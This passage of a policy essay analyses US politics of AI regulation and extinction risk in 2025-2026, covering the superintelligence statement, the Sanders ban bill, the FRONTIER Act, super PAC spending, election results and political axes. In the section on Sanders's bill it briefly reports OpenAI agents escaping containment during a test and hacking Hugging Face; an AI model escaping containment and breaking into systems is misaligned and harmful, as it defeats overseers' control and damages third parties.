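Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes this order and the White House's March 2026 proposal for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Although neither was a statute, some state politicians retreated. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, signed a replacement for the state's 2024 AI law in May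 2026, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against the original. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements.

### From Steve Bannon to Susan Rice

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an organization that campaigns against dangers from AI, published a call to prohibit developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported developing it.

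The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* has drawn more than 71,000 signatures. The signatories include Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, according to an AFP report on SpaceDaily. The institute's press release, which it later reposted as *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), also names the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Mike Mullen, the country's top military officer under George W. Bush and Obama.

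This statement addresses existential risk much more directly than the Senate vote did. Its introduction lists concerns that begin with people becoming economically obsolete, include the loss of liberty and dignity, and end with possible human extinction. The signatories' comments varied as widely. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said that developers themselves see a significant chance of extinction. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called the creation of superintelligent machines immoral as well as dangerous. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about systems that "groom our kids" and make fortunes from advertising.

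The statement is a good example of the common-cause argument, because people with different values found separate reasons to support the same prohibition. They could do so partly because the statement is short and does not settle who decides when scientists have reached a consensus, what counts as superintelligence, or how a government would stop a foreign laboratory. A nationalist and a supporter of the United Nations could both sign it and then disagree about whether foreign inspectors should enforce the ban. None of the prominent American signatories named here had a vote in Congress.

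### The pro-human declaration

In March 2026 the institute helped bring together a similar group in support of a longer text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The ​declaration lists 33 principles, which matches the organizers' count, though AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports 34. Bannon, Beck and Rice endorsed the declaration, as did the left-wing consumer campaigner Ralph Nader. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) lists the American Federation of Teachers, Progressive Democrats of America and the Congress of Christian Leaders among the organizations that supported it.

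The declaration repeats the call to prohibit superintelligence. It adds that people must be able to shut down powerful systems, and that AI systems must not be designed to copy themselves or resist shutdown. But only seven of the 33 principles come under the heading of keeping humans in charge. The rest cover monopolies, children, chatbots that pretend to be human, privacy, free speech and corporate liability. A campaigner who wants to prevent extinction gains allies from such a list, but also has to support their other causes.

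Some of the agreement depends on vague wording. The declaration says people should share broadly in the prosperity AI creates, which a socialist might read as a case for higher taxes and a conservative as a case for better jobs. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the country's main trade union federation, supported the spirit of the principles but attached its own statement, in which it asked for stronger labour rights and collective bargaining and denied that AI adoption is inevitable. Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project" to supplant people and their families. Both could support the same declaration, but they would probably disagree about a bill that strengthened unions.

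Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, linked these concerns when he told AFP that superintelligence could by definition replace every human job. They are related because a machine able to do all human work might also be hard to control, but they can call for different laws. For example, a government could tax the machines' owners and give everyone an income without making the machines any safer.

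### Sanders's ban and Trump's accord

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent socialist from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would turn something like the superintelligence statement into law. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. Sanders cited the incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

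The bill is stricter than the statement that Bannon and Rice signed. Its ban would be permanent, with no exception for a future scientific consensus, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office. Companies would also have to pause all advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had written safety rules. Someone who wants to stop superintelligence but distrusts federal agencies could therefore support the statement and oppose the bill.

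Superintelligence is also difficult to define in law. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Bernie Sanders's Senate office summarizes the bill as covering systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists further criteria, such as the ability to speed up AI research or to enter secured computer systems without permission. The Hugging Face attack suggests that some existing agents already meet the last criterion. Depending on how the criteria combine, companies could argue that the bill bans much more than superintelligence.

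Sanders combines fear of losing control of AI with anger at the rich. He said that a handful of "Big Tech oligarchs" must not decide the future of humanity. In March, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced an earlier bill that combined the same themes. According to the forum post *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*, it would have stopped the construction of AI data centres until Congress passed a law protecting working families, privacy, civil rights and "the future of humanity". A Republican who feared only the loss of control would have to accept the other protections to get a law addressing that fear. Axios notes that Sanders and Bannon both oppose data centres, but this doesn't mean that Bannon supports Sanders's bill.

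Axios reported in mid-September that Trump had publicly rejected guardrails on AI and said the only one needed was a strong and smart president. Around the same time, some House Democrats asked the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, to delay a recess until Congress had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026).

Two weeks later, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but the promises are voluntary and nobody can enforce them in court. Most Republicans in the survey of state legislators preferred this kind of soft governance. The accord suggests that even a president who dislikes regulation felt some need to respond to the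 danger, but it is weak evidence of a coalition because he made it with the companies and not with the Democrats who wanted a law.

### The bill with a sponsor from each party

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, tried to write a binding law together. Kelley (2026) reported their proposal in June 2026 in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. The proposal became the FRONTIER Act, which gained 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring.

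The bill covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so it would not affect ordinary software businesses. Those developers would have to report incidents, hire independent auditors and keep assessing the safety of their models. The Secretary of Commerce could order a company to suspend a model, even one used only internally, if the model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A Republican helped write the bill, which would set binding rules for a danger close in scale to human extinction. It is probably the best evidence from 2026 that left and right can agree on legislation as well as on public statements.

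Obernolte and Trahan's agreement depended on a compromise that would have barred states for three years from imposing new duties on AI developers over risk disclosure, audits or incident reports. On November 19, after the Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Trahan released a revised outline with "floor preemption", which would override state laws weaker than the federal one but keep stricter ones. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte had not accepted the changes by the end of the month, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

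The two sponsors seem to have disagreed about whether states may go further, although both had accepted audits and emergency powers. Companies care a great deal about this point. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, wants one standard that they can follow in all 50 states, and a federal minimum that states could exceed would not guarantee that. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports his association's estimate that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue that depends on the association's assumption that AI would be adopted faster.

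Not every Republican agrees with the industry on preemption. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, told a panel in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. A conservative can reach that position from the old principle of states' rights, without holding a left-wing view of corporations.

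### Who passed the state laws

Democrats have written most of the prominent state AI laws. Democratic majorities in California and New York passed laws on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models, and Democratic governors signed them. Connecticut's Democratic governor, Ned Lamont, signed a broad AI law in 2026 after the technology industry asked him to veto it. Democrats also wrote Colorado's 2024 AI law.

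Democrats control all these states, so almost any law there would have Democratic sponsors, and the pattern is less partisan than it looks. A better test is what Republicans do in states they run. Fiefia's bill in Utah, which he withdrew in 2026 but plans to reintroduce, would require companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. Florida's incoming Republican governor, Byron Donalds, supports state AI regulation. Some Republicans therefore want such laws, but Republican states have been slower to pass one on frontier AI.

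### Divisions inside the parties

Democrats disagree about how far to go in regulating AI. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul imposed a one-year moratorium on data centres, the first by any state. State senator Kristen Gonzalez, a progressive who had previously called for three years, is campaigning to extend it. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* describes their dispute as an early test of whether centrists and progressives can agree. In Congress, Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrats' leader in the House, would not rule out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee chairs lobbied against it to protect their own committees' jurisdiction, not for ideological reasons.

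Republicans are divided over technology companies. Humans First, a group led by the veteran Tea Party organizer Amy Kremer, has held protests against data centres in the name of Trump's voters. People familiar with the administration told Axios that the group has no influence in the White House, and critics accuse it of being a front for the left. But Blackburn's stand in 2025 shows that conservative distrust of technology companies extends to the Senate.

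Casar, who co-sponsored Sanders's ban, also hopes to work with libertarian Republicans against AI surveillance. Progressives and libertarians have long opposed government surveillance together, which fits the earlier point that liberty and authority form a separate axis from equality. They could easily agree to restrict the sale of personal data but disagree over a federal agency with the power to close an AI company.

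### What the two AI networks spent

AI companies and their investors backed both sides of the debate over regulation in the November 2026 elections, working through super PACs, which may spend unlimited money on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, whose donors included OpenAI president Greg Brockman and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wanted light regulation and a single set of national rules. Public First wanted stricter safeguards, and its donors included Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic itself gave millions to a nonprofit linked to Public First's network, but Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, notes that the company barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections.

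Each of the two networks had a Democratic and a Republican arm, evidently to gain allies in both parties. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican one, led Public First together.

The totals depend on who is counting and what is included. Public First gave its figure to the press, and NDTV Profit reports it along with a minimum figure for Leading the Future. Sledge, writing in The Intercept before the campaign ended, used federal records. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* gives the amounts raised.

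| What the figure covers | Whose count | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Public First's midterm spending | The network itself | More than $63 million |
| Leading the Future's midterm spending | NDTV Profit | At least $54 million |
| Both networks, primaries only | The Intercept, from federal records | $50.7 million |
| AI super PACs, in 68 House and Senate seats | Tech Influence Watch | $79 million |
| Money raised by Leading the Future | Scripps News | $125 million |
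| Money raised by Public First's campaigning arm | Scripps News | $80 million |

The first two figures add up to at least $117 million, well above the tracker's $79 million. The networks may have included general advertising and staff costs, and Leading the Future also spent over $2 million on Donalds's race for governor, which a count of spending on congressional races would exclude. The sums are large for a single issue but much smaller than the more than $445 million that Elon Musk spent on the elections, according to NDTV Profit.

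### The defeat of Alex Bores

The networks' biggest contest was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's law on frontier AI, ran and lost. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge's count from federal records gives a combined total of $21.3 million, slightly less than the sum of those figures.

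The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so the result does not show that Democratic voters rejected AI regulation. Public First outspent its rival, Leading the Future, by almost two to one, but its candidate lost. Other politicians may have learned from the race that writing an AI law attracts well-funded opponents, and teaching them this was presumably part of Leading the Future's purpose.

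It also lost Leading the Future some support. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. In October Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it. Both networks then largely stayed out of close races. Sledge found shortly before the election that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

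### What the November results can show

Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. The Leading the Future and Public First networks both claimed success. Of the 48 congressional candidates that Leading the Future backed, 41 had won and two races were still uncalled when NDTV Profit reported the figures. Ten of the 17 candidates that Public First backed won.

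These success rates, about 85 and 59 per cent, are weak evidence of either network's influence, because a group can raise its rate by giving money to people who would win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. Leading the Future likewise spent most of its general-election money on safe seats.

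Winning candidates don't always share their backers' views. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of Leading the Future's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails for AI. Public First helped elect Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote AI laws in California and Colorado. It also backed Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who has proposed evaluating AI systems for nuclear-related risks, a subject closer to existential risk than most of what candidates discussed.

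In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. According to Crowell & Moring, 56 per cent of voters in one exit poll considered AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. In the poll five months earlier, only 6 per cent had named AI as one of their top two issues. Public concern grew in between, but the questions also differed, since a voter can call ten issues major factors but name only two as the most important. The exit poll also asked about AI and data centres together, so its results can't separate fear of superintelligence from anger over electricity bills.

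The scale of the Democratic victory makes it hard to credit AI policy with the result. Suppose a Republican won a district by 6 points at the last election, and the average district then moves 9 points towards the Democrats. If a Democrat who campaigns against data centres wins by 4, the district has moved 10 points. The campaign can explain about 1 point beyond the national swing, and the Democrat would probably have won without mentioning AI. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare Democrats who campaigned on AI with similar Democrats in similar places who didn't. That comparison would miss any effect AI may have had on the national swing.

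The Senate race in South Carolina, a state Trump won by 18 points in 2024, shows why the results are hard to interpret. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" and won. Brad Carson took this as proof that supporting data centres doesn't help a candidate. But *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Democrats also won nearly every statewide race in Texas that night. Stan cites a Fortune tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans lost regardless of which AI network had backed them. If voters had mainly been punishing the AI industry's allies, the Republicans backed by Public First should have done better. The tally covers few races, but it fits a general rejection of Republicans better than a vote against AI.

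Local ballot measures are better evidence, because voters could reject a data centre without choosing a party. Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 measures, while NDTV Profit counts 43 cities that voted for restrictions. Opposition this lopsided must include many Republicans. But such measures probably reached the ballot where opposition was already strong, and a vote about water, noise and power prices reveals little about voters' views on extinction risk.

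Politicians mix fear of extinction with resentment of the rich. In his victory speech, Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, accused "tech titans" of building bunkers while warning that their own AI could wipe out humanity. Either sentiment could lead his voters to cheer that line.

### Whether AI is becoming a party issue

Congress now has many AI bills, and the choice of danger seems to affect who sponsors them. These are some of the proposals that Crowell & Moring describe:

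| Proposal | Sponsors named | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) | Catastrophic failures of the most powerful models |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Josh Hawley (Republican), Chris Murphy (Democrat) | Legal liability when AI agents hack computers |
| American Affordability and Jobs Act | Shelley Moore Capito (Republican) and others | Energy permits and the electricity costs of data centres |
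| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (independent), Casar and Ro Khanna (Democrats) | Loss of control, and a pause on advanced AI |
| AI Kill Switch Act (planned) | Ted Lieu (Democrat) | The ability to shut AI systems down |

The Senate voted 73 to 25 on November 9 to take up the bill on electricity costs. Later that month, House members from both parties started an AI safety caucus with more than two dozen members. Speaker Johnson and Jeffries both supported using the annual defence bill to limit chip exports, after a scandal over sales to China by Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. These agreements are real, but both parties already supported affordable electricity and competition with China. Proposals to stop or pause advanced AI altogether come mostly from the left.

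Other signs point towards a party divide. The president is the strongest source of party cues for Republican voters, and he has spoken against guardrails. After Hochul's moratorium, a White House official accused Democrats of wanting to stifle innovation and help China. Dozens of Democrats won on anti-technology platforms, according to NDTV Profit, and Miller and colleagues quote several who treat the result as a mandate to act against the companies. At least two of the four partisan triggers found in earlier state AI laws are now active in Congress, because the remedies have become stricter and the AI companies' biggest donors have mostly sided with Republicans.

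Several Republicans have drawn the opposite lesson from the election. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, told Politico that the party's message about beating China had failed with voters. If other Republicans agree, they have a reason to move towards regulation, which would narrow the gap between the parties. Republican distrust of Silicon Valley also predates Trump's alliance with it and may outlast his presidency.

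Republicans and Democrats seem to be dividing over corporate power and how strictly to regulate AI, and much less clearly over catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk could become a partisan issue too if voters come to see every AI safety law as part of a Democratic campaign against billionaires. Republicans who worry about losing control of AI would then have to defend safety laws to supporters who associate them with Democrats, as happened with climate change.

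Despite their majority in the new Congress, Democrats will need Republican votes to pass most bills. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so 56 Democrats would need four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take 67 senators and, with every member voting, 290 members of the House. Even if no Democrat defected, that would require at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans. Trahan can probably get her revised bill through the House without Obernolte, but it is unlikely to become law without Republicans like him.

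## Other political divisions proposed in place of left and right

Sanders and Bannon are at opposite ends of American politics, yet both want AI development slowed. Since the 1970s, several writers have predicted that alliances like theirs will become normal, because politics will increasingly be about how far people should let technology change them and the natural world. They have proposed new axes to replace or supplement left and right.

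A good axis would let someone predict what people want done about a dangerous technology from their other beliefs. It is of little use if someone has to know what people want done before placing them on it.

### Four axes from 1973 to 2014

In *Up-Wingers* (1973), the futurist FM-2030, born Fereidoun Esfandiary, argued that left and right were both out of date. He divided people instead into up-wingers, who looked to the sky and the future, and down-wingers, who looked to the earth and the past. He expected technology to conquer ageing, and families, cities and nations to give way to looser communities. He wrote more to recruit supporters than to describe politics. He classed people by whether they shared his hopes, so the down-wingers could include people with little else in common, such as a trade unionist, a bishop and a forester.

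Virginia Postrel, then editor of the libertarian magazine *Reason*, proposed a more careful division in *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998). She wanted to explain why the conservative Pat Buchanan and the environmentalist Jeremy Rifkin sounded alike on economic and technological change. Her "dynamists" welcome a future that nobody plans, in which people try things, fail and learn under a few general rules. Her "stasists" are either reactionaries, who want to preserve a stable order, or technocrats, who want to put experts in charge of change.

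Dynamism depends on people surviving their mistakes. Bostrom argued in a 2002 essay that trial and error cannot work for existential risks, because nobody would be left to learn from the error. A dynamist could accept this and make an exception for the few technologies that might kill everyone, but would then have to identify those technologies in advance, as a technocrat would.

In *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), the sociologist James Hughes added a third axis, for biotechnology, to the economic and cultural axes of politics. It runs from transhumanists to "bio-Luddites", who want to forbid people to enhance their bodies and minds. Hughes used it to explain why religious conservatives and left-wing critics of the biotechnology industry had joined forces against human cloning around the turn of the century. He meant the axis to supplement left and right, not replace them. He is a transhumanist of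 the left, and in much of the book he argues with transhumanists of the right.

*The Proactionary Imperative* (2014), by Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska, divides people by their attitude to risk. A precautionary person wants to hold back a risky innovation until there is good reason to think it safe. A proactionary person sees risk-taking as the way humanity improves and also counts the benefits people lose by waiting. The term "proactionary" comes from the transhumanist Max More. Fuller expected the political spectrum to rotate by ninety degrees, with free-market libertarians and technocratic socialists meeting at the proactionary end and religious traditionalists and Greens at the precautionary end.

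### Zimmer's up-wing and down-wing

In 2025, Zimmer's essay *A New Political Compass*, published in the magazine *Noema*, revived FM-2030's terms with a narrower meaning. Zimmer starts from a belief that left and right share, that politics should serve human beings. Liberals, socialists and conservatives all held this belief, though they disagreed about human nature. In the 1940s, researchers in the new field of cybernetics began to describe both organisms and machines as systems that process information. On that view, a person differs from a bacterium or a computer only in degree.

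Two groups drew opposite conclusions in the 1970s, when environmental crises made growth look dangerous. People who thought of life mainly as a web of connected systems wanted to keep the web in balance, which meant limits on what humans do. People who thought of life mainly as information saw no reason why it had to stay in flesh or on Earth. Zimmer calls the ecological group "Down" and the technological group "Up", and distinguishes seven positions:

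| Position | Aim | Example he gives |
|---|---|---|
| Far Up | Technological transcendence as soon as possible, whatever it costs humans | Effective accelerationism, some leading AI researchers |
| Up | Overcoming biological limits on thought and lifespan | Mainstream transhumanism, the Future of Life Institute |
| Centre Up | Choosing technologies that extend human management of the planet | The Breakthrough Institute |
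| Centre | The well-being of humans, animals and ecosystems together | The Planetary Health Alliance |
| Centre Down | Choosing technologies that reduce human disturbance of the planet | The Berggruen Institute, which publishes *Noema* |
| Down | Balance with the Earth, by giving up some technology and economic growth | Green parties that favour degrowth |
| Far Down | Shrinking human power over nature almost to nothing | The Dark Mountain Project, the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement |

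Zimmer applies the axis only to people who have moved their loyalty from humanity to life as a whole. Someone who opposes AI because it will put truck drivers out of work is still a humanist, so the axis does not cover them.

He claims that the two extremes reach the same conclusion about human extinction. People at the far up end see humans as a step towards something cleverer, while people at the far down end see them as a disease of the planet. In both views, he writes, human extinction "is not the end of the world", and he fears that these ideas could justify mass killing on a scale beyond the genocides of the twentieth century.

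Someone at either of these extremes might not mind if there were no people, contrary to the common-cause argument's assumption that people on every side want humanity to survive. A left-right scale doesn't help identify such people.

The evidence that the extremes have reached this point is mixed. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement wants humanity to die out, but by people choosing not to have children, and it has no political power. The Dark Mountain Project is a network of writers and artists who have lost faith in efforts to save industrial civilization, which is much less extreme than wanting humanity to die out. At the other end, founders of effective accelerationism, a movement to develop AI as fast as possible, have written that they have no particular allegiance to biological life.

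But Zimmer also quotes Elon Musk's phrase "biological bootloader" (a small program that starts a larger one) as an example of seeing humans as disposable. In the 2014 post that made the phrase famous, Musk said he hoped people were not merely that. Zimmer's description of the far up position is also partly true by definition, since he reserves the position for people who would accept any harm to humans. It is unclear how many people with power over AI hold that position.

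### Maps of AI factions

Other writers have given up on axes and simply list the camps. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, counts six:

- the Tech Right, who expect abundance from AI and want little regulation;
- AI Safety, who fear catastrophe and want binding rules for the leading companies;
- AI Ethics, who care most about harms such as bias;
- AI Populists, who object to the people in control of AI more than to the technology;
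- MAGA Populists, the part of Trump's base that distrusts the technology companies;
- Pragmatists, who work on the wording of bills.

The guide explains well why people who use the same words disagree. According to an earlier edition of *The AI Factions*, "safety" means preventing extinction to the safety camp, preventing discrimination to the ethics camp and protecting children to MAGA populists, while the Tech Right hears an excuse for regulation that benefits big incumbents. "Accountability" can mean testing models or breaking up companies. A senator who promises "AI safety and accountability" could please four of the six camps without choosing a policy.

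Six groups will fit more people than a line with two ends, but there are many ways to draw the groups, and other writers draw them differently. Mint's *MAGA is divided over the promise and perils of AI* finds two factions on the American right, secular techno-libertarians and religious conservatives, while The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* finds three. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) lists Eliezer Yudkowsky among the effective altruists, whom it separates from the "safetyists" who campaign for regulation. Gage puts him in the safety camp, as a leader of those who would shut down advanced AI altogether.

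Two accounts even put the same organization on opposite sides. Gage lists the Alliance for a Better Future as a pro-AI ally of the Tech Right that spent money on Republican Senate candidates. The American Conservative calls it socially conservative and quotes one of its advisers, who compared unconstrained AI development to a runaway train. Perhaps the group changed, or its donors and advisers want different things, but either way a voter could not have inferred what it wanted from its faction.

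Party also predicted who won in November better than faction did. Among the Public First-backed candidates Gage names, all four Democrats won and four of the five Republicans lost. Given the national swing, this shows only that factional divisions have not replaced party divisions at elections.

### Sorting eight actors

A small test can show how well left-right and up-down predict what people want done about frontier AI. The eight hand-picked actors below are prominent and have said or done enough for others to check where they belong on each axis, but they are not a representative sample.

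The two rules are deliberately simple. Under the first, people on the left should want frontier AI halted or regulated, and people on the right should want it left free. The second rule is the same, with "down" in place of left and "up" in place of right. In the loose, popular sense used here, "up" means transcending natural limits through technology, and "down" means living within them. "Halted" covers both a ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced development.

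| Actor | Left-right | Up-down | Wants frontier AI | Left-right prediction | Up-down prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders | Left | Down | Halted | Correct | Correct |
| Timnit Gebru | Left | Down | Regulated | Correct | Correct |
| Steve Bannon | Right | Down | Halted | Wrong | Correct |
| Josh Hawley | Right | Down | Regulated | Wrong | Correct |
| Marc Andreessen | Right | Up | Left mostly free | Correct | Correct |
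| Peter Thiel | Right | Up | Left mostly free | Correct | Correct |
| Dario Amodei | Unclear | Up | Regulated | None possible | Wrong |
| Future of Life Institute | Neither | Up | Halted | None possible | Wrong |

Left-right gets four actors correct and two wrong, and makes no prediction about the other two. Up-down gets six correct and two wrong.

Several of these placements need defending. Sanders belongs on the down side only weakly, because of his long opposition to nuclear power and fracking. He talks mostly about jobs and billionaires. In Bowden's *Bernie Sanders calls for pause in AI development*, he asks what people will do when there is no work and whether Musk or Thiel worries about it. That is a left-wing argument, and it doesn't mention natural limits.

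Bannon is easier to classify. Salon's *Summoning the demon* (2025) quotes his complaint that AI's builders are seeking "eternal life" because they reject the beliefs of the Judeo-Christian West. Mint reports that Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, has said that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist". Bannon signed the call to prohibit superintelligence but has since asked for milder measures, namely a slower pace and a national regulator. Moving him from "halted" to "regulated" would not change either score.

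Amodei belongs on the up side because of his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which he hoped that AI could compress decades of medical progress into a few years and perhaps double the human lifespan. His political money has gone to a network that backs both parties. Placing him on the left because he is close to effective altruism, most of whose members are on the left, would give the left-right divide one more correct answer.

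Replacing one actor in the sample is enough to remove up-down's apparent advantage over left-right. If Yudkowsky, a transhumanist who wants advanced AI shut down, replaces Hawley, up-down gets three actors wrong and left-right gets one wrong, though left-right also cannot place three others. Left-right would do better if the sample included Elizabeth Warren, who backed a pause on advanced AI in September according to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026), and worse if it included a Democrat who opposes regulation, which it currently does not.

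The result also depends on reading "up" and "down" loosely. By Zimmer's own definition, Sanders, Gebru, Bannon and Hawley are not on the axis, because they speak for human beings and not for life as a whole. The other four, Andreessen, Thiel, Amodei and the Future of Life Institute, are all on the up side, and the rule is right about two of them, no better than chance.

Neither the left-right axis nor the up-down axis separates those who want a halt from those who want rules. Of the three actors who want a halt, one is on the left, one is on the right and one is neither. On the up-down axis, two are down and one is up.

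Postrel's axis would get all eight right, with Andreessen and Thiel as dynamists and the other six as reactionaries or technocrats. But this result is almost guaranteed, because wanting the government to control a new technology is most of what makes someone a technocrat in her scheme. Calling someone precautionary because they want a pause is circular in the same way. Hughes's axis avoids this circularity, since a person can favour longer lives and cleverer brains without having any opinion on AI law, but it gets the same two wrong as up-down does.

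### Why a campaign against superintelligence counts as up-wing

The Future of Life Institute was campaigning to slow AI well before its statement on superintelligence. In March 2023 it circulated a letter asking for a six-month halt in AI training, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025). In September 2026 it had Sanders and Bannon speak at its Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. Yet Zimmer puts it on the same wing as the accelerationists, one step closer to the centre.

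He has reasons for this view. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, has written about how much of the universe a superintelligence could settle. The people who now fear AI most and the people who build it also have common roots. In *A guide to the AI tribes*, Justen traces both groups to the Extropians, a transhumanist mailing list of the 1990s. Its members included Yudkowsky, then a teenager, Bostrom, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. Yudkowsky then wanted to bring about greater-than-human intelligence as quickly as possible, but he later decided it would probably kill everyone.

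Yudkowsky changed his mind about the danger without giving up his hope for a transhuman future. A person's place on the up-down axis reflects what they would like to happen if all went well, but the policies they want from governments now depend just as much on how likely they think it is that things will go badly.

Someone who values a vast future may even have more reason to wait. If humanity's descendants could flourish for a billion years, a ten-year pause would give up a hundred-millionth of that future. If the pause lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point, it would gain ten million years on average. Bostrom made this argument in 2003, and it implies that a committed up-winger should accept long delays for small gains in safety.

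An up-winger who cares about people alive today would weigh a pause in AI differently. About 60 million people die every year, so if AI would soon cure ageing, a ten-year pause could lead to hundreds of millions of preventable deaths. Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) similarly argues that slowing AI will cause deaths. He also thinks fears of extinction are overblown, so he sees no benefit from a pause to offset them.

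People on the down side also disagree about the danger. Bannon and Sanders both talk about AI escaping control or transforming the human species. Gebru thinks talk of superintelligence distracts from harms that companies are already causing. She and Sanders might support the same law, but preventing extinction would not be her reason.

Alternatively, the institute may have moved since its founders formed their views, which would make the label out of date. Its recent allies include people who call transhumanism the enemy. But Amodei and Yudkowsky present the same difficulty, so the problem is not limited to one badly placed organization.

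The up-down divide has a serious weakness as a way to understand existential risk. Many of the people who did most to make AI extinction a public issue are up-wingers, but the divide predicts that up-wingers would be on the other side.

### Left and right inside the new axes

Andreessen writes in his manifesto that techno-optimism is "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy", and that its supporters may be on the left or the right. He also praises free markets, predicts that central planning will fail, and rejects a universal basic income. He lists sustainability and social responsibility as enemy ideas, as well as existential risk, and names Postrel, Milton Friedman and Friedrich Hayek among the patron saints of techno-optimism. A socialist could want more technology as much as Andreessen does and still object to much of this.

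The old division also reappears at both ends of the other axes:

| Position | Left-wing version | Right-wing version |
|---|---|---|
| Stasist | Rifkin, who fears corporate control of living things | Buchanan, who wants to protect national industry and tradition |
| Transhumanist | Hughes, who wants public health systems to offer safe enhancements to all | Libertarians, who would leave enhancement to buyers and sellers |
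| Proactionary | Technocrats who want the state to organize risk-taking | Entrepreneurs who want the state out of the way |
| Precautionary | Greens | Religious traditionalists |
| Wants AI slowed | Sanders, who wants a treaty with China and protection for workers | Bannon, who wants to cut China off and defend the nation |

Bannon and Sanders, who are close together on the up-down axis, illustrated the last row of the table when they spoke one after the other at the Pro-Human Assembly. Sanders hoped that Trump and Xi Jinping would agree to pause advanced AI together. Bannon wanted to end all exchange of chips and knowledge with China. WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reports that he also wanted to send Chinese nationals in American laboratories home. Bannon's policies would make Sanders's treaty much harder to negotiate.

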